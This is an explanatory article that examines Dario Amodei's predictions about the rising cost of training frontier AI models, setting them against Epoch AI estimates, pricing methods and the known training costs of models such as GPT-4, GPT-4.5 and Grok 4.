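# Dario Amodei's predictions that training a frontier AI model would cost $10 billion and then $100 billion

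## What Amodei predicted, and when

Dario Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He previously led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, with revenue running at $47 billion a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026).

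Between 2023 and early 2025, when Anthropic was far smaller, Amodei told several interviewers that the cost of training a leading AI model would rise from about $100 million to $1 billion and then to $10 billion within a few years. From mid-2024 he also spoke of $100 billion. These were separate predictions, made on different dates and with different hedges, and they did not always refer to the cost of the same thing.

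### The argument from scaling

A training run is one continuous job, run on many chips, in which a model learns from data. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word across a vast amount of text, and training adjusts its internal settings slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers expected larger training runs to produce better models.

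Amodei based the predictions on experiments at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues varied the size of their models and the amount of data and found that the prediction error fell along smooth curves, later called scaling laws. In a March 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he recalled that the group measured these trends when a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue at $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion. So the figures predate the interviews that made them known. The group first used them as steps on a curve, each ten times the last, to consider what a model could do at each step, and calendar years were added later.

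Nobody knows why the curves are so smooth. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about this in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* (2023), Amodei guessed that language has a few common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, and that each tenfold increase in scale lets a model pick up more of the tail. He added that the average error is predictable, sometimes to several significant figures, but the arrival of a particular skill such as arithmetic is not. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that a $10 billion model would predict text better than a $1 billion one, but much less confident about what it would be able to do. The predictable gains were still enough to persuade developers to spend more. The research group Epoch AI attributes the rapid expansion of training to them, and estimates that training compute (the computing work that goes into a model) grows about fourfold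 a year.

In April 2024, Amodei explained why he measures the scale of AI training in dollars on The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, which a blog reposted as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*. He said that bigger models need more chips and that more data keeps the chips running for longer. Chips multiplied by time is "essentially dollar value" because usually "you rent them by the hour". At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, running 20,000 chips for 100 days would take 48 million chip-hours and cost $96 million. Running ten times as many chips for the same 100 days would cost nearly $1 billion.

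### The forecasts in order

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic already expected that its planned frontier model, with the working name Claude-Next, would require spending a billion dollars over 18 months. The model was meant to be ten times more capable than the strongest AI of the day. TechCrunch obtained an investor pitch deck describing these plans, and Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarised its report. Such a budget can cover experiments and failed attempts as well as the final training run, so it is weak evidence for a $1 billion training run.

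Patel raised the $10 billion figure that August in his interview with Amodei, which he first published under a title that included the words "$10 Billion Models". He suggested that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had cost something like $100 million, and Amodei replied that the order of magnitude was "not wrong". Patel then asked how Anthropic would keep up in two to three years, when its giant rivals would be doing $10 billion training runs. Amodei accepted the premise and discussed whether staying at the frontier would be worth the trade-offs. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that he expected spending on the largest models to rise "by like a factor of 100 or something". A hundredfold increase from $100 million matches Patel's $10 billion, but Amodei gave no year for it.

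He gave the years in September, in a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published as *Improving AI* (2023). He also explained that the compute needed for training grows with the product of model size and data, so if compute rises by a factor of *n*, each should grow by √*n*. A hundred times the compute thus gives a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text. Amodei concluded that inference, the running of finished models for users, would not become much more expensive. This affects how plausible the forecast is, because a company can earn back a large training bill only if customers can afford to use the model.

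In the same week as the Klein interview, Amodei spoke with the investor Elad Gil at Google Cloud Next, in a talk that Wu (2024) recorded and summarised in *Dario Amodei & Elad Gil*. He argued there that training costs would come down, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic CEO Amodei on where LLMs are headed, enterprise use cases, scaling*. This seems to contradict what he told Klein, but his remarks to the Council on Foreign Relations suggest how he would reconcile the two. He told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year, while the amount companies will spend on the best model rises "something like 10X a year", since each dollar now buys a smarter and more valuable product. He had made the same argument in his January 2025 essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

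Amodei also spoke with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, on the fund's podcast *In Good Company* in June 2024 (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Dario Amodei CEO of Anthropic*, 2024). The last interview in the series was with Lex Fridman that November, and the wording below comes from Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

| Interview | Sum | Year given | Thing priced |
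|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Midha, September 2023 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 | 2023 | The most expensive models so far |
| September 2023 | On the order of $1 billion | 2024 | Models from several companies |
| September 2023 | Several billion, "perhaps even $10B" | 2025 | Models |
| The Ezra Klein Show, April 2024 | About $100 million, within a factor of 2 or 3 | 2024 | Training a current model |
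| April 2024 | Close to $1 billion | Release in late 2024 or early 2025 | Models then in training |
| April 2024 | $5 or $10 billion | 2025 and 2026 | Training a model |
| Norges Bank Investment Management, June 2024 | $10 or $100 billion | "2025, 2026, maybe 2027" | Funding for a model |
| June 2024 | Of order $10 billion | Could start in 2025 | Training a model |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, November 2024 | About $1 billion, within a factor of 3 | 2024 | Models existing or in training |
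| November 2024 | A few billion | 2025 | Not restated |
| November 2024 | Above $10 billion ("may") | 2026 | Not restated |
| November 2024 | $100 billion | By 2027 | Clusters |
| Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | $10 billion | "now we're getting to" | Training a model |
| March 2025 | Tens of billions or more | None | Chips that the leading companies are building up |

### The remark to Tangen

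The June 2024 remark immediately drew headlines, but it is the hardest of these statements to interpret. Tangen had asked how far away artificial general intelligence was, so Amodei's answer was mainly about what models would be able to do. He said that "if we go to 10 or a hundred billion", and if algorithms and chips both keep improving at their present pace, there was "a good chance" of models "better than most humans at most things".

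Amodei forecast the spending in an aside within that condition: "and I think that will happen in 2025, 2026, maybe 2027". The aside doesn't depend on algorithms or chips, so a reporter who leaves out the "if" distorts the claim about human-level ability more than the claim about spending. The spending forecast is vague, though. The top of the range is ten times the bottom, the period covers three years, and he didn't pair either sum with a year. One listener could fairly conclude that he predicted $10 billion by 2027, and another that he predicted $100 billion by then.

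Tangen asked whether a $10 billion model would come the next year. Amodei answered that training at roughly that cost "could start sometime in 2025", which would allow for a finished model in 2026. When Tangen pointed out that few companies could take part in such a race, Amodei said Anthropic had raised a little over $8 billion since its founding. That total was less than the cost of one $10 billion model.

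Amodei discussed what might stop the spending itself in other interviews. He told Patel that he was describing what the economy would do if "left to itself", and that safety concerns or governments might slow it. At the Council on Foreign Relations he listed an interruption to the supply of chips first, followed by a stock-market fall large enough to cut AI companies off from capital.

The headlines left out most of this. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* continued with "$100 billion models coming", which gives the top of the range without the lower figure, the years or the conditions, though the article quotes the sentence in full. ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model?* also led with the larger number. It opened by saying that costs could reach that figure "over the next decade", about three times as long as the period Amodei gave, and included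 the correct years and the conditions further down. In *How Much Does It Cost to Develop and Train AI?*, written for Entrepreneur, Shibu (2024) described $100 million as the lower end of the cost of training AI, whereas Amodei had given it as the current cost of a model. The Decoder's April headline about the Klein interview, *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars*, was better because "up to" at least indicated a range.

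A Tom's Hardware reader mocked the forecast's wide range, comparing it to a prediction that the site would run another AI article between six hours and a year from now, at a length of 400 to 40,000 words. The criticism is fair to the sentence as quoted but less fair to the interview, in which Amodei gave a narrower answer to the follow-up question.

### How the forecasts changed

Amodei's timeline for $1 billion models barely changed. In September 2023 he expected them in 2024, and by April 2024 he said they were already in training, with some due only in early 2025. That November he put most frontier companies at about $1 billion, give or take a factor of three (roughly $330 million to $3 billion).

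The earliest date Amodei gave for a $10 billion training run slipped by about a year, from 2025 to 2026. He first predicted "several billion" for 2025, with a small chance of $10 billion, and then $5 or $10 billion for 2025 and 2026. By November 2024 he expected only "a few billion" in 2025, with more than $10 billion possible in 2026. His central guess for 2025 had hardly changed, but he no longer expected that a run might reach $10 billion that year. In March 2025 he said that the industry was now getting to $10 billion, which does not make clear whether anyone had begun a run of that size.

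Even the slower schedule implied that spending would accelerate. Epoch AI's fourfold annual growth is in computation, and because chips do more computation per dollar each year, spending on a training run should grow less than fourfold a year if the trend continues. Going from $1 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2026 means more than tripling spending each year. The tenfold annual rise that Amodei described in March 2025 would be a much sharper break with the trend.

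Klein brought up the $100 billion figure before Amodei did. In April 2024, he asked Amodei whether $100 billion would come next, and argued that costs like these would shut out all but the largest players. Amodei said he basically agreed about the expense, but he didn't repeat the number or give it a date. Two months later, he used the figure himself when talking to Tangen.

In November, Amodei switched partway through an answer from the cost of models to the cost of clusters, which are large groups of chips connected so that they can work on one training run. Fridman had asked about the expense of ever bigger data centres. Amodei began with companies operating at a scale of about $1 billion and said, "Those are the models that exist now or are being trained now." For 2027, he spoke of "hundred billion dollar clusters". The Lex Fridman Podcast transcript has "their ambitions to build" these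 clusters, probably a mishearing of "there are ambitions". Amodei also said he thought that "all of that actually will happen", but he did not specify whether 2027 was the year construction would start or the year the clusters would be switched on.

Reporters interpreted the figures differently. The data-centre trade publication DCD read the whole series as a forecast of cluster size and wrote that $100 billion data centres were on the horizon. The Marketing AI Institute took the figures up to 2026 as the cost of a single training run and applied only the last figure to clusters. The question Amodei was asked supports DCD's reading, while his opening words support the institute's. The difference matters because a cluster lasts for years and can carry many runs, so a company that owns $100 billion worth of chips can spend far less than that on one model. Of these statements, only the remark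 to Tangen gives $100 billion as the cost of a model, and there it is the upper end of a range.

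## What counts as the cost of training a model

People use "training cost" for at least three different sums. One is the cost of the final training run or runs that produce the released model. A second, wider sum covers all the R&D compute behind the model, including experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases. The third, usually the largest, is the purchase price of the cluster.

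The estimated cost of GPT-4 depends heavily on what is counted. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Epoch AI, estimated that the final training run cost OpenAI $40 million and that the hardware it ran on cost $800 million to buy. The first version of the study put the hardware cost of the whole development, including experiments, at $90 million.

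Amodei's forecasts and Anthropic's 2023 budget together cover all three measures of cost. The cost of a cluster can reach a given dollar figure years before the cost of a single training run does.

### Two ways to price a run

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply the GPU-hours in a training run by the hourly rental price of a GPU. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working, or rented, for one hour. Amodei reasoned this way in the Klein interview. The rental price includes electricity, networking and the cloud company's profit.

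A company that owns its chips has no hourly bill, so the other method works out an amortised cost, which is the share of the hardware's price that matches the share of its useful life spent on the run. Cottier and colleagues started from the price of the chips, servers and networking, and subtracted the value lost before training began. They assumed that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, or about 28% in a year. On that assumption, a 100-day run on new hardware uses up a little under 9% of its value. They then added the cost of electricity.

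Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as the amortised ones. Cottier and colleagues think the rental estimates are too high for most frontier models, because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. When the researchers asked cloud companies for quotes, some were well below the public prices, so by default they used the cheaper rate for a three-year commitment. Their amortised figures err on the low side, because they leave out the data-centre building, its staff and its maintenance.

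Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised method, but checks against two known costs were inconclusive. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million to train, and the rental estimate of $1.5 million was closer than the amortised estimate of $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the project's accounts imply that the final run cost about $1.2 million, which is closer to the amortised estimate of a little under $1 million than to the rental estimate of $2 million. Cottier and colleagues consider their amortised estimates accurate only to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, so the two methods differ by less than the uncertainty in a single estimate.

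Neither method counts staff, so the $40 million for GPT-4 includes no salaries. The study included staff only in a separate calculation of the full development cost of GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The authors took the number of named contributors to each model, assumed that a typical one gave about a fifth of their working time, and multiplied by typical industry pay. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the development cost when pay included company shares, and 19% to 33% when it didn't. Energy made up 2% to 6%, and hardware the rest.

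### From the size of a run to its price

Developers rarely publish their GPU-hours, but analysts can often estimate the size of a run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, another Epoch AI study, use this formula to turn FLOP into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

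Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The part in brackets is the work one chip does in an hour.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be roughly the size of the run for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the run would need about 4 × 10⁸ GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $0.8 billion. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what xAI paid.

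For a fixed budget the calculation is shorter: divide the dollars by the hourly price.

| Cost of the run at $2 per GPU-hour | GPU-hours | H100s needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| $0.8 billion | 4 × 10⁸ | About 170,000 |
| $10 billion | 5 × 10⁹ | About 2.1 million |
| $100 billion | 5 × 10¹⁰ | About 21 million |

By late 2025, customers worldwide had received chips with the computing power of roughly 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A $100 billion run on these terms would have needed more computing power than all those chips combined.

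A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months are uneconomic, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and algorithms. A run of that length costing $10 billion would still need about 800,000 H100s.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 15% to 35% for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 15%, the $0.8 billion run would cost $1.9 billion.

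The price of $2 an hour is also low for late 2026. The H100 rented for $2.95 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and at that price the example costs about $1.2 billion. Published prices vary much more. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of AI tools for scientists, reports that in September specialist cloud companies listed the H100 at about $2 to $3.50 an hour and the largest clouds listed it at $7 to $11. Customers often pay less than the advertised price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53, though the two samples are not strictly comparable. Prices may fall, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a recent glut.

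The number of chips in a $10 billion run depends on which chips are used. Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, more than three times as much as an H100. At those prices, $10 billion would rent about 1.4 million H100s for 100 days, or about 440,000 B200s. With newer chips, the same money buys more computation, about 35% more each year by Epoch AI's estimate. A run with a fixed number of FLOP therefore gets cheaper over time, but Amodei's forecast is in dollars, so cheaper computation doesn't change it.

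### From the price of a cluster to the price of a run

Data centres are usually measured by the electrical power they can use. In *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion in capital expenditure (the money spent up front on buildings, chips and power equipment), plus $0.9 billion a year to run.

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a run is to spread the site's capital expenditure evenly over five years. That gives $7.6 billion a year, or $8.5 billion with running costs, so using the whole site for 100 days costs about $2.3 billion. By the same method, a 100-day run on a $100 billion cluster of about 2.6 gigawatts would cost about $6 billion, and an 8.6-month run would cost about $16 billion.

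Five years is a simplification, because chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, and the money invested also has a cost. Epoch AI allows for both and still estimates $8.5 billion a year, because it charges more than a fifth of the price of servers each year and less than a fifth of the price of buildings, and the differences roughly cancel. The lifetime of the chips matters more, since the annual cost rises to about $13 billion if they last only three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven. Over that range, the 100-day run on a $100 billion cluster would cost from $5 billion to $9 billion.

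The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the power counted is that of the computing equipment or the whole site. The $38 billion is for a site whose computing equipment can draw one gigawatt, and the whole site draws more because of cooling and other losses. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

By the same conversion, a 100-day run costing $10 billion would use a cluster whose equipment and buildings are worth about $160 billion, and a run costing $100 billion would use one worth about $1.6 trillion. These figures apply only if the whole cluster works on one run. Companies also use their clusters for experiments and inference, so one model's share may be much smaller.

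### How much R&D compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each devoted less than a quarter of their R&D compute spending to final training runs.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% (about $500 million) |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
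| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched this spending with models released about a quarter later, since companies pay for a model's development before they release it. They then estimated the cost of the final runs with the formula above. Because they did not know the companies' utilisation or hourly prices, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. It is unclear which range they used for utilisation during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the main text gives 5% to 20% and the appendix gives 1% to 10%.

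The OpenAI figures come from press reports about documents that investors saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI started with a reported $3 billion for training. The reports also gave $1 billion for research, a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and treated the $1 billion as one year's share, so it counted $2 billion. The total excludes the $1.8 billion that OpenAI spent on inference.

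The estimate for GPT-4.5 alone, another input to the 9.6% figure, assumes 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU per hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million, and the highest give about $1.2 billion. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wide enough to make 9.6% a rough figure.

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers fees to outside compute providers but not hardware the company owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

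All three shares measure money, not computation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the dollars.

A sample of three companies is also too small to explain the differences. Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier spend relatively less on experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's spending fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. Neither Google nor Anthropic is in the sample, and the OpenAI figure is from 2024.

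Some evidence from other projects suggests that final runs are a small part of the total. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) found that final runs for Moshi, a speech model, took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the R&D compute, depending on the component and the stage of training. Moshi was a much smaller project than GPT-4.5, but the study could count the failed and exploratory runs that outsiders have to estimate.

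Epoch AI's earlier work had suggested that the final run takes a much larger share of compute. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a middle value of 2.2, which makes the final run about 45% of the total. They based this on GPT-3, OPT-175B, BLOOM and Meta's general use of its chips. Part of the difference arises because a company's yearly R&D compute also covers basic research and models it never releases. The older multiplier is therefore a poor guide to how much of a company's budget goes into the models it sells.

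News reports often don't separate the cost of final training runs from total spending on R&D compute. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, a sum that Epoch AI counts as R&D compute. If final runs made up about a tenth of R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, $10 billion of R&D compute would include only about $1 billion of final runs, probably divided among several models. A single $10 billion final run would imply about $100 billion of R&D compute, unless the company put a larger share of its budget into that run.

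## What individual models have cost

No model with a public cost estimate has clearly had a $1 billion final training run. The highest central estimate is $490 million, for xAI's Grok 4. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so most of these figures are outsiders' estimates.

| Model | Year | Cost of final training run | Kind of figure | Pricing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | $40 million | Estimated | Amortised |
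| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2023 | $30 million | Estimated | Amortised |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 2024 | "a few $10M's" | Disclosed | Not stated |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | About $6 million | Disclosed | Rental |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | About $390 million | Estimated | Rental |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | $490 million | Estimated | Both |

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Amodei's predictions started from a 2023 estimate that the most expensive models cost about $100 million to train, within a factor of two. Cottier and colleagues estimated less than half of that for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but much of the gap comes from the pricing method. Amodei uses rental prices, which on average give about double the amortised cost that Cottier and colleagues used. Doubling their GPT-4 estimate gives $80 million, well within Amodei's range.

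The figure for Gemini Ultra is less certain. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which it rents out but does not sell, so they have no purchase price. The researchers estimated what a TPU costs to make and what a comparable GPU would sell for, and took the geometric mean of the two.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. It used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and judged that training probably lasted from May to September 2024. Taking the middle of each of its ranges gives about 63,000 H100s running for 122 days at $2.12 per GPU-hour, or about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, there is roughly an 80% chance that the cost was between $200 million and $750 million. A cost of $1 billion is possible but unlikely.

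Grok 4 probably cost somewhat more. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what xAI had said about training Grok 3 and assumptions about how far the company scaled up. At $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, the run would have cost about $490 million. The amortised cost is also $490 million, without the usual twofold gap between the two figures. Electricity would have cost about $40 million, as much as the total amortised estimate for GPT-4.

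Both methods use the same count of chip-hours, though, so any error in it would affect both, and xAI's public statements are vague. Doing Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million chip-hours would have required average utilisation of about 57%, which is high for a large run. At the 35% assumed in the earlier example, the cost would be about $0.8 billion, still less than $1 billion.

Both models' costs fall near the bottom of the range that Amodei gave for most frontier companies in November 2024, about $330 million to $3 billion. His $1 billion forecast was roughly right, though probably two or three times too high for the models whose costs outsiders can estimate. His $10 billion forecast is much further off, since a $10 billion run would cost about 20 times as much as training Grok 4.

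The highest known training cost had not risen much by mid-2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database, using amortised costs in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026, the record was about $400 million, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. However, the database has cost estimates for only some models, so actual spending can rise without changing the record.

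### The models of 2026

There appears to be no reliable public figure for the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models. Some marketing websites give a size or cost for Mythos but cite no source. Figures for Google's Gemini 4 and xAI's Grok 5 also seem to be missing, since in a 2026 summary of its findings Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

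吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training project so far. An OpenAI research executive said that pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas.

Running 100,000 GPUs for 100 days takes 240 million GPU-hours. That would cost $480 million at $2 an hour, or $2.3 billion at the $9.52 an hour that Nvidia's newer B200 chip rented for in late November 2026. OpenAI probably pays less than the market price, but the calculation leaves out all training after the first stage. GPT-6 Astra may well have cost more than $1 billion to train. A cost of $10 billion looks unlikely, because even an 8.6-month run on 100,000 B200s would cost about $6 billion at $9.52 an hour.

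### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the DeepSeek essay

The only cost Amodei has disclosed for one of Anthropic's own models is far below his forecasts. In January 2025 he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "a mid-sized model that cost a few $10M's to train", and that its training had not involved a larger or more expensive model. He was denying rumours, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*, that Sonnet had cost billions of dollars and that Anthropic had trained it on data generated by a larger, unreleased model called Opus 3.5.

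The second denial makes the first more meaningful. If an expensive model had generated Sonnet's training data, the figure of a few tens of millions of dollars would have left out much of the cost of producing Sonnet.

Amodei would not give an exact figure for Sonnet, but his comparison with DeepSeek implies an upper limit. The Chinese company had reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million. Amodei estimated that the cost of a given quality falls fourfold each year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models on the scaling curve. A model like V3 should therefore cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that", which implies that Sonnet cost no more than about $48 million, eight times the reported cost of V3. This limit is approximate because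 the factors of four and two are Amodei's rough guesses.

Anthropic trained Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, which puts the training in early 2024. In April of that year, Amodei told Klein that a current model cost about $100 million and that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion. At about the same time, Anthropic was training Sonnet, its most successful model, for less than half of what he said a current model cost and about a twentieth of his figure for those in training.

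DeepSeek calculated its $6 million figure for V3 by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final run by an assumed rental price. Bank of America called a figure of $5.58 million "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei accepted the number but objected to people comparing it with the billions that American companies spend in total. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, worth about $1 billion, or more than 150 times the reported cost of the V3 run. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many chips.

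Amodei argued that cheaper training leads AI companies to spend more, whereas many people took DeepSeek's low cost as a sign that they would soon need less money. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If researchers find a way to train twice as efficiently, a company can get the 40% model for $5 million, or spend the original $10 million on a model that solves about 46%. Amodei expects companies to spend the full $10 million and then raise their budgets further, limited only by their finances, because a more intelligent model is worth so much more.

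This argument depends on the value of better models rising faster than the cost of training them, which the essay mostly asserts without evidence. Sonnet supports only part of the argument. It probably cost about as much to train as GPT-4 and beat GPT-4 on almost every benchmark, so Anthropic used the efficiency gains to make a better model, but it did not spend ten times as much on training. Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price, so some of the gains also went to customers.

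Amodei nevertheless predicted that American and Chinese companies would soon train "multi-billion dollar models". He added that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The larger sum is the price of the chips, not of one training run. His DeepSeek figures imply a price of $20,000 per chip, so two million chips would cost $40 billion. A $38 billion data centre can support a 100-day run costing about $2.3 billion, so this prediction could come true without anyone training a $10 billion model.

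### What Sonnet says about the forecasts

The Sonnet case could suggest that Amodei's forecasts were far too high. The Decoder wrote that many people considered Sonnet the most capable language-only model at the time of the essay, and it had cost perhaps a thirtieth of $1 billion. Similarly, Epoch AI (2025) found that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. A company can evidently lead the field without paying for the largest training run.

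The other reading is that the cost of a mid-sized model is weak evidence about the cost of the largest runs. Amodei's forecasts started from the most expensive models of 2023, and Sonnet was not meant to be that kind of model. The essay mentions that companies use some of their spare chips to train larger models that are not yet ready or need more than one attempt. OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5 within months of Sonnet, at around ten times the cost.

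The second reading is better for testing the forecasts, because a cheap model doesn't rule out an expensive one. But Amodei often spoke of what "a model" would cost, and listeners could easily conclude that any company would need $1 billion to compete in 2024, which Sonnet's lower cost disproves.

### Reinforcement learning and experiments

Since late 2024, developers have spent more on reinforcement learning. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. He said companies were working quickly to raise spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's first reasoning models took 1% to 30% of the compute used for the models they were built on.

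Reinforcement learning used to produce a released model counts as part of the final training run and adds to its cost. It costs more per FLOP than pretraining because the model has to generate many attempts, and chips run at lower utilisation when generating text than when processing training data. If a company achieves 25% utilisation in pretraining and 5% in reinforcement learning, a reinforcement learning stage with a tenth of pretraining's FLOP would cost half as much as pretraining. An estimate based on FLOP alone can therefore miss much of the rise in cost.

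Spending on experiments and synthetic data lowers the final training run's share of total spending. Companies have to test new training methods, often at several scales. These costs helped keep final runs to about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Companies can also build several models on the same pretrained model. Denain and Wu count the shared pretraining only once, so a later model in the series may add little more than the cost of its reinforcement learning. Sharing pretraining makes the cost of a model harder to define and lets a company release a series of better models without a new record-breaking training run.

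The available breakdowns of spending end in 2025, so it is unclear which effect has been stronger since then. Reinforcement learning could have made final runs much more expensive while spending on experiments grew just as fast. Either way, large budgets are weak evidence of a $10 billion run. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and a single run of that size would have used all of it.

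### A slower forecast

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues forecast training costs by extending the historical trend. Among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they were released, the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Starting from GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023, they calculated that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They noted that Amodei expected a run costing nearly that much in 2024, earlier than the trend implied.

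Their trend is uncertain too. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth is 2.0-fold to 2.9-fold, which implies a training cost between about $560 million and $2.3 billion at the start of 2027. Epoch AI's more recent *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts cost growth above that interval, at 3.5-fold a year, and growth in training compute at fivefold. Extending each growth rate from GPT-4 gives very different dates for reaching Amodei's figures.

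| Forecast | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2024 | 2025 or 2026 | By 2027, for clusters |
| 3.5-fold growth a year | Late 2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 2.4-fold growth a year | Late 2026 | Mid-2029 | Early 2032 |

The costs of known models are closest to the slowest growth path. Growth of 2.4-fold a year implies a cost of about $310 million in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which cost more than that. For July 2026 the same trend implies about $740 million, but the highest known cost was still roughly $400 million. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have meant a $2.6 billion run by then. A costly but undisclosed run in 2026 could change this comparison, and GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate.

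The same researchers underestimated how fast clusters would grow. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarises their study, extended the trend in power use and suggested that AI supercomputers would need about a gigawatt by 2029. Epoch AI was already listing a data centre of about 1.1 gigawatts in 2026. Clusters have grown faster than the known cost of training runs, which is consistent with the lower figures for training costs because a site of that size need not devote all its chips to one run.

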